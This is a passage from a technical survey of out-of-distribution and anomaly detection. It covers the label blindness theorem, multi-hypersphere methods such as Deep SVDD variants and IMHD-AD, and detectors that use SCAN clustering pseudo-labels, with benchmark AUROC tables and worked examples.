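The entropy H(y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the value of y is. If eight people appear equally often in a collection of photographs, the identity of the person has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out who it is. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing z reduces this uncertainty:

I(z; y) = H(y) - H(y | z)

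Here H(y | z) is the uncertainty about y that remains when z is known. If z and y are independent, the mutual information is 0.

The loss from the previous section, I(x; z) - β I(z; y), is called the information bottleneck loss. Here x is the input, z is its features, and y is the training target, which does not have to be a class label.

Suppose each photograph shows one of eight people with one of four expressions, and all 32 combinations are equally common. The network's task is to identify the person, and β is 2.

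| What the features record | I(x; z) | I(z; y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and expression | 5 bits | 3 bits | -1 |
| Person only | 3 bits | 3 bits | -3 |
| Expression only | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Recording the expression costs 2 bits and does not help to identify the person, so the best features leave it out.

### The label blindness theorem

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training target depends only on x₁. Consider all representations z that keep all the input's information about the target. Those that minimise the information bottleneck loss must have I(x₂; z) = 0. The reasoning is the same as for domain feature collapse, with x₂ in place of the domain features.

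Choosing different normal data does not help. If the user keeps only photographs with three of the four expressions, the eight people remain equally common and identifying them is the same task. Yang and colleagues conclude in a corollary that if the class labels depend only on x₂, the features contain no information about the labels, whichever classes the user treats as normal.

If the fourth expression is surprise, a surprised face gets the same features as a happy face of the same person. Any anomaly score computed from these features has the same distribution for normal and OOD faces, so the AUROC is 50%.

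Training a network to identify people requires identity labels, but tasks that need no labels can have the same effect. In one common task, the network predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The positions of the eyes and mouth are enough to determine how a face has been rotated, whatever its expression.

Real features are rarely exactly independent, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of mutual information. If normal and OOD inputs are equally common and the features carry 0.1 bits of information about which kind an input is, any detector using them misclassifies at least 32% of inputs. At 0.01 bits, the minimum is 44%.

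### The adjacent OOD test

To look for label blindness, Yang and colleagues introduced the adjacent OOD test. It treats a random 25% of a dataset's classes as OOD and the other 75% as normal, and averages the results over three random splits. It resembles a leave-one-class-out test with more classes held out. They used three datasets whose classes look alike:

- **Faces:** about 36,000 photographs of seven facial expressions.
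- **Cars:** about 16,000 photographs of 196 car models, distinguished by make, model and year.
- **Food:** 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes.

Under Doorenbos and colleagues' invariants definition, a new expression would not count as OOD here, because expression already varies in the training data. Yang and colleagues do count it as OOD, because a classifier would give it a wrong label. They also argue that users cannot rule out such inputs, since a collection of diseases assembled today cannot include future ones.

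The supervised baseline is a network trained with class labels, which flags images whose highest class probability is low. The other detectors learn from the same images without labels:

- SimCLR trains a network with the standard contrastive loss, which MSCL modifies.
- The rotation detector trains a network to recognise how far an image has been turned.
- The diffusion detector hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in with a generative model and measures how much the result differs from the original.

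| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |

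Apart from SimCLR on Food, every result from training without labels was within six points of guessing. Small differences between these results mean little, since the standard deviation across splits was as high as 4.6 points on Faces. The supervised baseline was clearly better but still poor, with an FPR95 between 81% and 89%, compared with 95% for guessing.

As with domain feature collapse, low scores alone do not prove that the features lack the relevant information. On Cars, the networks also had only about 42 training images per car model, each reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, which may hide small differences between car models. A map of the image regions that most affected SimCLR's output on Faces gives more direct evidence. The mouth and eyebrows, which people use to read expressions, had little effect. However, this is only one example and does not measure the mutual information.

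Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that unlabelled training did better on CIFAR. SimCLR with nearest neighbours reached 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 68.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.3% and 78.3% for the supervised baseline. The rotation detector with nearest neighbours reached 71.4% on CIFAR-10 but only 48.1% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that SimCLR learns more of the relevant features on these datasets and that the classes in CIFAR, such as aeroplanes and dogs, overlap less in appearance.

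The SimCLR detectors that failed on new faces, cars and dishes recognised CIFAR images as OOD with an AUROC of at least 98.1%. Testing them only on OOD images from a different dataset would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### Zero-shot detection with CLIPN

A zero-shot detector does not train on the normal images at all. CLIPN extends CLIP, the model that matches images with text, by also learning what it means for a description not to fit an image. The user supplies the names of the normal classes but no labelled images. Yang and colleagues tested three ways of calculating its anomaly score:

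| CLIPN score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 58.7% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Competing-to-win | 47.0% | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Agreeing-to-differ | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

With its best-performing score, CLIPN beat the supervised baseline on Cars and Food but not on Faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the captions in its pre-training data. Many captions include the make and model of the car pictured, whereas the word "angry" often appears with images without a human face, such as a picture of an angry fist.

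The theorem does not cover pre-training with text, so these results do not test it. The score that did best on Cars and Food did worst on Faces, so users still have to choose settings without outliers to test them on.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that the class features are completely irrelevant to the training task. SimCLR doesn't quite fit this assumption, because it learns to tell photographs apart, and expression can help distinguish two photographs of the same person. The theorem also assumes that training compresses the features as far as possible. Ordinary training does not directly penalise unnecessary information, so a network may learn to identify people and still record their expressions. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

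The corollary has the same gap as the proof of domain feature collapse. Suppose the normal data contains three expressions, and a network outputs the person's identity together with a signal that is 0 for these expressions and 1 for surprise. This network has the same loss as one that outputs identity alone, but it would detect every surprised face. Minimising the loss therefore allows label blindness but does not guarantee it. Since the signal does not lower the loss, a user cannot rely on the network to learn it.

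The theorem does not directly apply to an OC-SVM on fixed inputs, because no network is trained and no features are discarded. A Gaussian kernel compares inputs on all their features, including any that record the expression. An OC-SVM can still miss a new expression if differences between people or lighting dominate the distances, but rescaling the features might help. If the OC-SVM uses features from a network that has discarded the expression, no choice of kernel or ν can recover that information.

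### A training target that never changes

Deep SVDD gives every normal input the same target, the centre c. Yang and colleagues exclude targets that never vary, but the same loss can be applied to this case:

1. The target y always equals c, so H(y) = 0.
2. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity, so I(z; y) = 0 for every representation z.
3. Every representation, including a constant one, therefore keeps everything the input reveals about the target, which is nothing.
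4. The loss reduces to I(x; z). Its minimum is 0, and a constant representation reaches it.

The Deep SVDD training target permits features that carry no information, as in hypersphere collapse. A rotation task at least requires features that encode the image's orientation.

This calculation, too, shows only what training allows. The ideal detector maps normal inputs, and no others, to c, so it also has I(x; z) = 0 over the training data.

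DASVDD also trains the network to reconstruct its input, so the target varies between examples. But reconstruction may depend more on the background or lighting than on the features that define a new class.

### When class labels help

Label blindness suggests that labels should matter most when new classes closely resemble the normal ones. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by representing the normal data as a graph. Each point in the graph is an image or an altered copy of one. Without labels, the link between two points is stronger the more likely they are to be copies of the same image. Labels add links between images of the same class. The features come from the main eigenvectors of the graph's matrix of links, and a form of contrastive training learns equivalent features.

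Du and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how much labels improve the separation between normal and OOD data. The bound is larger when the OOD data is strongly linked to the normal data and when the normal images are weakly linked to one another without labels. In an artificial example with three normal classes, labels reduced the error from 9% to 0 for nearby OOD data, while the error for distant OOD data was already 0 without them.

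Their measure of error favours the detector because it uses the best straight boundary between normal and OOD features. Finding that boundary requires OOD examples, which a one-class user does not have. The theorem also compares upper bounds on the two errors, so it does not prove that the actual error falls by the stated amount.

Experiments with CIFAR-100 as the normal data support the general pattern. When Du and colleagues fitted the boundary using examples from the OOD dataset they tested on, labels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 89.0%. For house numbers, the AUROC was already 99.96% without labels. When they fitted the boundary using unrelated random images, labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 points for CIFAR-10, to 67.7%, and by about 6 points for more distant OOD data.

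### Larger pre-trained networks

A pretrained model can also supply features that distinguish classes, without labels for the normal data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) used DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without training it further. Like MahaAD, its detector applies the Mahalanobis distance to all the normal data without class labels. One test used CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The other two used 200 ImageNet classes, with OOD images from two collections of similar pictures, SSB-hard and NINCO.

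| DINOv3 network | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against SSB-hard | ImageNet against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

With an older network, MahaAD had reached only 76.6% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. A detector can therefore recognise new classes even when its training data pools many classes without labels. Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, a more complex detector that trains a small diffusion model on the same features. On the ImageNet tests, the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small network to 0.5 with the large one, so the choice of features mattered more than the choice of score.

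The pattern also holds for text. In a test of detecting unfamiliar kinds of user requests, the Mahalanobis distance reached 79.1% with features from the older language model BERT and 90.3% with features from Qwen3-4B.

These results are consistent with the label blindness theorem. A network pre-trained on a large, varied set of images may need many more features for its task than one trained only on faces, and these can include the features that define a new class. But Barkley and colleagues did not run the adjacent test on Faces, Cars or Food, where the relevant differences are finer.

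On narrow datasets, frozen features have so far been weaker than features trained with labels. The tests on missing classes in *Domain Feature Collapse* were also adjacent tests. In them, detectors that used networks trained with labels had average AUROCs of 73% to 79%, compared with 65.1% for nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 features. The comparison used a small DINOv2 network, so larger models may narrow the gap. Training with labels was not always enough. On kidney tissue, the reversed FPR95 for missing classes was 89.3% with frozen features and between 82% and 93% with a ResNet-50 trained on labels.

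### Can OOD detection be learned at all?

Even with perfect features, training on normal data alone may not be enough to choose the best detector. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this problem can be solved. They call OOD detection learnable if, for every combination of normal and OOD data under consideration, the same training procedure approaches the best performance available to its family of models as the training set grows. Their framework covers any number of normal classes, including one.

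They prove that detection is not learnable in general if normal and OOD data may overlap. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs are spread evenly either between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. A user who knew which case applied could rank inputs in that half of the range as more anomalous and get an AUROC of 75%. But the training data is the same in both cases, and an equal mixture of the two kinds of OOD input has the same distribution as the normal data. For any score, the two AUROC values must therefore average 50%, however much normal data is available, so a score that gets 75% in one case gets 25% in the other.

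This example also connects learnability to label blindness. Happy and surprised faces differ in the original photographs but overlap completely in features that record only the person's identity. Poor features can make a task impossible even if the original inputs contain enough information.

OOD detection is not always learnable, even when normal and OOD inputs are separate. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable in this setting only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that we can infer little from the result about a realistic training set. They also find more favourable conditions, such as when OOD images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that users should not expect one algorithm to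 work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive when uniform learnability is relaxed to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Suppose OOD inputs always lie some distance from the normal data, but that distance can be arbitrarily small. No fixed number of training points is enough for every distance, but a nearest-neighbour detector can handle any particular distance with enough data. The weaker requirement does not help with the overlapping example above, because the two cases produce identical training data however much the user collects.

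## One hypersphere for each class

A single ball around several normal classes also covers the gap between them. Multi-sphere methods instead draw several smaller balls and accept any input that falls inside at least one. They differ mainly in whether they need class labels to assign training inputs to balls, and in how they keep the balls apart.

If ball k has centre cₖ and radius Rₖ, the position of an input relative to its boundary is

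sₖ(x) = ‖φ(x) - cₖ‖² - Rₖ²

This is negative inside the ball and positive outside it. The anomaly score is the smallest value over all K balls:

f(x) = minₖ sₖ(x)

With one ball of radius 1 around each of the two discs, normal points score between -1 and 0. Points from a new class in a disc of radius 1 around the origin score at least 4² - 1 = 15, so the AUROC is 100%, up from 0% with the single ball.

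More balls also mean more chances to accept an OOD input. If each of ten balls independently accepted 5% of OOD inputs, together they would accept 1 - 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* uses a similar argument for its claim that one pooled detector beats separate detectors for each class. But its proof assumes that the pooled detector's error on an input is the average of the separate detectors' errors, which is not true of a ball around the two discs. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with two normal classes show little difference. Across all 45 pairs, the AUROC ranged from 41% to 76% for pooled Deep SVDD and from 41% to 75% for two separately trained models.

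### Dividing unlabelled data among the balls

Without labels, the method has to find the groups and the balls at the same time. There are about half a million ways to split just 20 points into two groups, so some early methods alternated between fitting a ball to each group and reassigning the points. *Deterministic Annealing Multi-sphere Support Vector Data Description* also fits several balls, because real data may come from several distinct distributions. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* describes the earlier approaches as all heuristic, and instead states the whole task as a single optimisation problem.

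Ghafoori and Leckie added a neural network in *Deep Multi-sphere Support Vector Data Description* (2020), or DMSVDD. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *One-class Text Classification with Multi-modal Deep Support Vector Data Description*, give its objective as

(1/K) Σ Rₖ² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, s(xᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

where s(xᵢ) is the position of training input i relative to the ball with the nearest centre. With K = 1, this is soft-boundary Deep SVDD. The method needs no labels, only a starting number of balls, which can change during training.

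The ball of a rare class can still shrink to a single point. As in soft-boundary Deep SVDD, enlarging a ball lowers the objective only if enough training inputs lie outside it, in this case more than νn/K. With 1,000 training inputs, two balls and ν = 0.20, the threshold is 100, so a group of 50 gets a ball of radius 0. This happens once ν exceeds K times the group's share of the data, which is the same limit as for the OC-SVM with far-apart groups.

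Hu and colleagues tested how much extra balls help on news articles, treating one topic at a time as normal. Their method, mSVDD, compares each article with all the balls and gives nearby ones more weight. Its average AUROC over 13 topics was 86.1% with one ball, 86.2% with three and 86.3% with five or ten. DMSVDD, starting with ten balls, averaged 86.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that some topics have a simple distribution that needs only one ball, and that models with more balls are harder to train. The test therefore provides little evidence about normal data with clearly distinct classes.

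### One ball per labelled class

Class labels remove the grouping problem. Pérez-Carrasco, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Class Deep SVDD*, give each class its own centre and minimise

Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) - cₖ‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

where the inner sum covers the nₖ inputs of class k. Dividing by nₖ gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The objective has no term that pushes classes apart, so they stay separate only because their centres differ.

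They tested the method on measurements of how the brightness of objects in the sky changes over time. The data had 14 subclasses in three groups. For each group, they held out one subclass at a time and trained on the rest. The table shows the average AUROC over the held-out subclasses:

| Group | Deep SVDD, one ball | One ball per subclass | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, such as supernovae | 58.9% | 68.1% | 63.0% |
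| Stochastic, such as quasars | 66.9% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| Periodic, such as eclipsing binary stars | 67.7% | 90.6% | 74.0% |

Separate hyperspheres did better than Deep SVDD for 11 of the 14 subclasses. They brought no average gain on the stochastic group, where an autoencoder, which uses no labels, did much better. Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that the high variability of these objects may be the reason, and that the autoencoder benefits from having to reconstruct its input.

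### Deep-MCDD and its class-wise Gaussians

Lee and colleagues replace each ball with a round Gaussian distribution in their method, Deep-MCDD. Class k has a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, both learned along with the network. With d features, the distance of an input from the class is

Dₖ(x) = ‖φ(x) - μₖ‖² / (2σₖ²) + d log σₖ

If y is the label of a training input x, the network minimises the average of

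D_y(x) - (1/ν) log [exp(b_y - D_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(bₖ - Dₖ(x))]

where each bₖ is a learned constant. The first term pulls inputs towards the mean of their class. The second is an ordinary classification loss, which penalises the network if an input is also close to other classes. Here ν only sets the balance between the two terms and does not limit the share of outliers. The anomaly score is the smallest Dₖ(x).

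The classification term penalizes merging classes. If the network maps K equally common classes to the same point, it can do no better than give each class a probability of 1/K, so this term is at least (log K)/ν. With two classes and ν = 0.1, that minimum is about 6.9, whereas the term can be close to 0 when the classes are well separated.

Lee and colleagues compared Deep-MCDD with two scores computed from an ordinary classifier, all trained with the same labels. These are the average AUROCs in leave-one-class-out tests on four datasets:

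| Dataset | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance to nearest class | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GasSensor, 6 classes | 74.3% | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Shuttle, 7 classes | 60.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| DriveDiagnosis, 11 classes | 42.5% | 83.8% | 87.0% |
| MNIST, 10 classes | 73.6% | 72.9% | 88.7% |

All three scores rely on labels, so Deep-MCDD's advantage must come from how it uses them. Having one centre per class is not enough to explain it, because two other networks that classify inputs by their nearest class centre were much worse at detecting new classes. Those networks were trained only to tell the known classes apart, while Deep-MCDD is also trained to pull inputs towards the centre of their class.

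The gains on photographs were less consistent. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as OOD, Deep-MCDD scored 87.0% with a ResNet, slightly below the 88.6% obtained with the highest class probability. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC for ImageNet images from 62.1% to 81.2%.

### IMHD-AD: other normal classes must stay outside

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced IMHD-AD, which also uses class labels but keeps explicit balls. It minimises

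Σₖ [Rₖ² + (1/(νnₖ)) Σ max(0, sₖ(xᵢ)) + (1/(μmₖ)) Σ max(0, -sₖ(xⱼ))] + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first inner sum runs over the nₖ inputs of class k and penalises those outside their ball. The second runs over the mₖ inputs of all other normal classes and penalises those inside it. The constants ν and μ set the two penalties. IMHD-AD needs no outliers, because the other normal classes serve as counter-examples for each ball.

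Dividing by nₖ protects rare classes. If a class's ball contains no points from other classes, the best radius leaves at most a fraction ν of that class outside, however rare the class is.

The centres and radii are part of the network's last layer, as in IMD-AD, the single-ball method described earlier. Expanding the square gives

sₖ(x) = ‖φ(x)‖² + wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ

with wₖ = -2cₖ and bₖ = ‖cₖ‖² - Rₖ². Training adjusts wₖ and bₖ like any other weights, while a constraint keeps every centre at distance 1 from the origin. The user can also see which ball accepted an input, or how far it lay outside each one.

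Unlike the IMD-AD of Yang and colleagues, IMHD-AD has no labelled outliers to guard against hypersphere collapse, and its objective allows collapse. If the network maps every input to one point, all the centres lie at that point and all the radii are 0, then every sₖ is 0. No input counts as outside its own ball or inside another, so every term of the objective except the weight decay is zero, the lowest possible value. The results below suggest that training did not end in this collapsed state.

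### Tests with two and three normal classes

Yang and colleagues ran IMHD-AD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two or three normal classes and the remaining classes as OOD. For each setting, they tried five random combinations of normal classes. They compared it with Deep SVDD, DMSVDD and two methods that use labels:

- MC-SVDD is a kernel method that draws a boundary for each class.
- DeepMAD, from *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, trains a separate network for each class. The network pulls that class towards a centre and pushes the other normal classes at least a set distance away.

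The averages over the five combinations were:

| Method | Class labels | MNIST, two / three | Fashion-MNIST, two / three | CIFAR-10, two / three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 91.5% / 83.1% | 84.6% / 73.1% | 52.1% / 57.2% |
| DMSVDD | No | 91.1% / 85.4% | 80.5% / 81.2% | 69.8% / 71.0% |
| MC-SVDD | Yes | 92.9% / 83.1% | 79.6% / 69.1% | 55.8% / 58.6% |
| DeepMAD | Yes | 92.6% / 93.4% | 80.3% / 72.2% | 70.0% / 78.8% |
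| IMHD-AD | Yes | 96.8% / 96.4% | 96.7% / 96.7% | 90.3% / 89.2% |

IMHD-AD had the highest score in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and DMSVDD did better in the other two, both on pairs of MNIST digits. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10 with two normal classes, where Deep SVDD scored between 46.5% and 61.3%, DMSVDD between 63.2% and 75.7%, and IMHD-AD between 89.3% and 91.4%.

Using several hyperspheres did not always work better than using one. On Fashion-MNIST, DMSVDD averaged four points lower than Deep SVDD with two normal classes, but eight points higher with three.

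Labels alone do not explain IMHD-AD's lead, because DeepMAD had the same labels and scored 20 points lower on CIFAR-10 with two classes. DeepMAD's setup was probably not unusually poor, since its scores there, from 57% to 76%, fall within the range of 54% to 76% that *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* reports over all 45 pairs of classes. MC-SVDD may have been at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues left its kernel width at the default. They also did not include an ordinary classifier trained with the same labels, which would show whether the hyperspheres matter.

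The paper lists a single random seed, 42, for its experiments and doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs. This is unlikely to matter for a gap of 20 points, but it makes the small differences on MNIST hard to interpret.

### What the AUROC measures in these tests

Yang and colleagues computed a one-vs-rest AUROC for each known class and averaged the results. If the "rest" includes the other known classes, the average also measures how well a method separates known classes from each other, which is a different task from detecting new ones.

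Suppose a detector separates two known CIFAR-10 classes, A and B, perfectly, but scores half the unseen images like A and the other half like B. The smallest signed distance then gives an AUROC of 50%, because every unseen image looks normal.

Now take only the score for ball A, with 1,000 test images per class. The "rest" contains 1,000 images of B, 4,000 unseen images that resemble B and 4,000 that resemble A. The detector ranks the first two groups correctly and guesses on the third, so the AUROC is

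(1,000 + 4,000 + 0.5 × 4,000) / 9,000 = 77.8%

With three known classes, the same calculation gives 87.0%, close to IMHD-AD's average of 89.2% on CIFAR-10. The one-vs-rest average can therefore be high even for a detector that fails to detect new classes, though this does not mean that IMHD-AD fails to detect them.

The paper does not make clear whether every method's AUROC was computed in the same way. Deep SVDD gives each input only one score, so ranking class B as more anomalous than class A raises the AUROC for A and lowers it for B. Even if it recognised every unseen digit, its average on MNIST with two known digits could not exceed about 95%. Yet the paper reports 96.5% for Deep SVDD on the digits 0 and 6. The researchers may have left the other known digit out of the "rest" or fitted a separate model to each digit. An AUROC computed from the smallest signed distance, with all known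 classes treated as normal, would settle the question.

### A small ball can accept a large region

Yang and colleagues also tested IMHD-AD on artificial two-dimensional data with four normal classes of different shapes. The OOD inputs formed an arc whose centre was close to one of the normal classes. The tests used the same data, seed and training settings and varied only the network.

A linear network largely preserved the layout of the data and separated the arc from the normal classes. A deeper network classified the normal data with an accuracy of 0.974, but its AUROC for the arc was only 0.578. Its balls had an average radius of 0.289, compared with 0.644 for the linear network. The deeper network had made the balls smaller but had also folded the arc towards them.

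The two discs show how this can happen. IMHD-AD requires centres at distance 1 from the origin, so with one output feature they can be -1 and 1. A linear network that computes x₁/5 maps the right-hand disc to values between 0.8 and 1.2, so its hypersphere has a radius of 0.2. A new class centred at (15, 0) maps to about 3 and is easy to reject.

A nonlinear network can compute tanh(x₁), which rises smoothly from -1 to 1 and is almost flat beyond x₁ = 4. The right-hand disc then fits in a ball of radius 0.0007 around 1, but so does every other input with x₁ above 4, including the whole new class at (15, 0). The objective favours this second network because its balls are smaller. Both networks classify the two normal classes perfectly and reject a new class in the gap, so a user could not detect this problem from the classification accuracy or the loss.

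Requiring other normal classes to stay outside does not prevent this, because the requirement constrains the boundary only where those classes lie. In this example, no normal class lies to the right of the right-hand disc.

### Choosing the number of balls

One hypersphere per labelled class may not be the best number. A labelled class can contain several distinct groups, such as the five narrower classes in each broad class of CIFAR-100, and a single hypersphere around them may again cover empty space.

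Without labels, the training loss is a poor way to choose the number of balls, because more balls can always fit the data more closely. If each training input has its own ball of radius 0, the loss is zero apart from weight decay, but the detector rejects almost every new input, as an OC-SVM does with a very narrow kernel. Testing on held-out normal data would detect too many balls but not too few, since one large ball accepts almost all new normal data.

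The balls can be wrong even when their number is right. Suppose a third normal disc of radius 1 is centred at (30, 0), and the user fits three balls by alternating between fitting them and reassigning each point to the nearest centre. If two balls start in the third disc, each takes half of it. The smallest circle around half a disc is the circle around the whole disc, so these two balls become identical. The remaining ball has to cover the other two discs, so it has a radius of 6 and again includes the gap between them. Reassignment doesn't change this arrangement, although its average squared radius is 12.7, compared with 1 for the best arrangement.

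A ball can also end up empty. If every training input is nearer to another centre, nothing pulls the ball towards the data, and its radius shrinks to 0. An empty ball does little harm by itself, but it leaves fewer balls to cover the data.

Starting with more balls than necessary makes it less likely that two groups have to share one, but it then requires a way to choose which balls to keep. Hu and colleagues take DMSVDD's slightly better results on some topics as a sign that discarding "bad" balls is sometimes necessary. However, a ball with few training inputs may contain either a rare normal class or a few outliers that got into the training data, and the two can look the same without labels.

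## Finding the classes by clustering

Several of the multi-sphere methods needed class labels to assign images to balls. When the normal data falls into recognisable groups, clustering may supply approximate labels instead. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, clustered unlabelled images and then trained a network using the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as OOD, this raised the AUROC from 86.5% to 93.3%. By 2026, a detector without clustering had reached 97.0% on the same test, using features from a newer, larger network.

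### How SCAN groups images

The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats. The groups can differ greatly in size and need not match the classes. Cohen and colleagues therefore used a method that Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) introduced in *SCAN*. It has three steps:

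1. Train a network on the unlabelled images with a contrastive loss, and find each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the resulting features.
2. Train a classifier with K outputs to put each image in the same cluster as its neighbours.
3. Take the images that the classifier assigns with more than 99% confidence, and train it further to give strongly altered copies of them the same cluster number.

In the second step, let pᵢ be the list of K probabilities that the classifier gives image i, and let p̄_c be the average probability of cluster c over the whole dataset. The loss is

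-(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(pᵢ·pⱼ) + λ Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

where j runs over the neighbours of image i. The first term is smallest when the classifier confidently puts an image and its neighbours in one cluster. On its own, it would allow the classifier to put the whole dataset in a single cluster. The second term prevents this because it is smallest when all clusters have the same size. Van Gansbeke and colleagues set λ to 5.

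They measured accuracy by matching clusters to the true classes in the way that gave the highest score. On CIFAR-10, k-means on the contrastive features reached 65.9%. SCAN reached 81.8% after the second step and 87.6% after the third, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained with labels. They also used no labels to decide when to stop training. In the second step they kept the network with the lowest loss, and they stopped the third when the number of confident images levelled off.

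### From pseudo-labels to a detector

Cohen and colleagues turned the clusters into a detector as follows:

1. Run SCAN on the normal images with K = 10.
2. Take a separate network, pre-trained on a large dataset, and fine-tune it (train it further) to predict each image's pseudo-label. This takes five passes through the data.
3. Average the network's weights over the ends of the five passes.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest training image in the features of the averaged network.

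Fine-tuning pulls the images in each cluster together and moves the clusters apart. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of an OOD image often came from several normal classes, each of which had something in common with the image. In the examples Cohen and colleagues show, the neighbours after fine-tuning came from a single class and resembled the OOD image less.

The separate network matters because training also erases some of what a network learned earlier. When Cohen and colleagues initialized SCAN itself with pre-trained weights and used the resulting features, the AUROC was 89.3% instead of 93.3%.

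Averaging the weights means that a user with only normal data doesn't have to choose which pass to use. The AUROC after the individual passes was 92.9%, 88.9%, 92.9%, 92.6% and 92.3%, and without outliers they could not have known to avoid the second. The averaged network had a higher AUROC than any of these.

| Network | Labels used for fine-tuning | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
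| ResNet-152 | None (no fine-tuning) | 86.5% |
| ResNet-152 | k-means clusters | 87.3% |
| ResNet-152 | SCAN clusters | 93.3% |
| Vision transformer | SCAN clusters | 96.7% |
| Similar method by Fort and colleagues | True classes | 98.4% |

The k-means labels brought almost no gain, so the quality of the clusters matters a lot, but they don't have to be perfect. SCAN's clusters matched the true classes for about 88% of images, and the detector trained on them still came within two points of the one trained with true labels. The vision transformer was pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet than the ResNet was, so its advantage may come from the pre-training data as well as its design.

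The first row is DN2, the nearest-neighbour detector. Doorenbos and colleagues reported only 79.2% for it on this pair of datasets, also with a ResNet-152. Cohen and colleagues compared the directions of the feature vectors instead of using ordinary distance, which may explain part of the difference. MSCL's results differ too, at 90.0% here and 78.3% in Doorenbos and colleagues' study. It is therefore safer to compare results within one study than between studies.

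Clustering also helped without pre-training, which added little with the small ResNet-18. A ResNet-18 trained with SCAN on CIFAR-10 alone reached 90.2% with the nearest-neighbour score, compared with 90.8% for a pre-trained one fine-tuned on the pseudo-labels.

### Why nearest neighbours tolerate wrong labels

Detectors trained with class labels often compute an image's Mahalanobis distance to each class and use the smallest as the anomaly score. Every image in a class affects the class's mean and covariance, so a few wrong labels can distort both. The nearest-neighbour score does not use the labels after fine-tuning.

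The two discs show how large the effect can be. With correct labels, the origin, which lies midway between the discs, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 from either class, while no normal point scores above 4.

Now suppose the clustering algorithm puts 10% of each disc's points in the wrong cluster. The mean of the left-hand cluster moves from (-5, 0) to (-4, 0), and its variance along the first axis rises from 0.25 to

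0.25 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9.25

The origin's score is now only 4²/9.25 = 1.7, lower than the scores of many normal points. For a new class in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the AUROC falls from 100% to about 82%, while that of the nearest-neighbour score stays at 100%.

This comparison holds the features fixed. In practice, fine-tuning on wrong labels also makes the features worse, and a nearest-neighbour score cannot correct that. Cohen and colleagues found that the best score varied between datasets, and preferred nearest neighbours because they make fewer assumptions about the data.

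### Does the number of clusters matter?

The CIFAR-10 results used K = 10, the true number of classes, which a user might not know. Cohen and colleagues also varied K with ImageNet-30 as the normal data, photographs of birds as the OOD inputs, and CLIP's image encoder as the pre-trained network. The AUROC was 99.1% with 10 clusters, 98.3% with 20 and 98.9% with 30, compared with 93.8% without fine-tuning.

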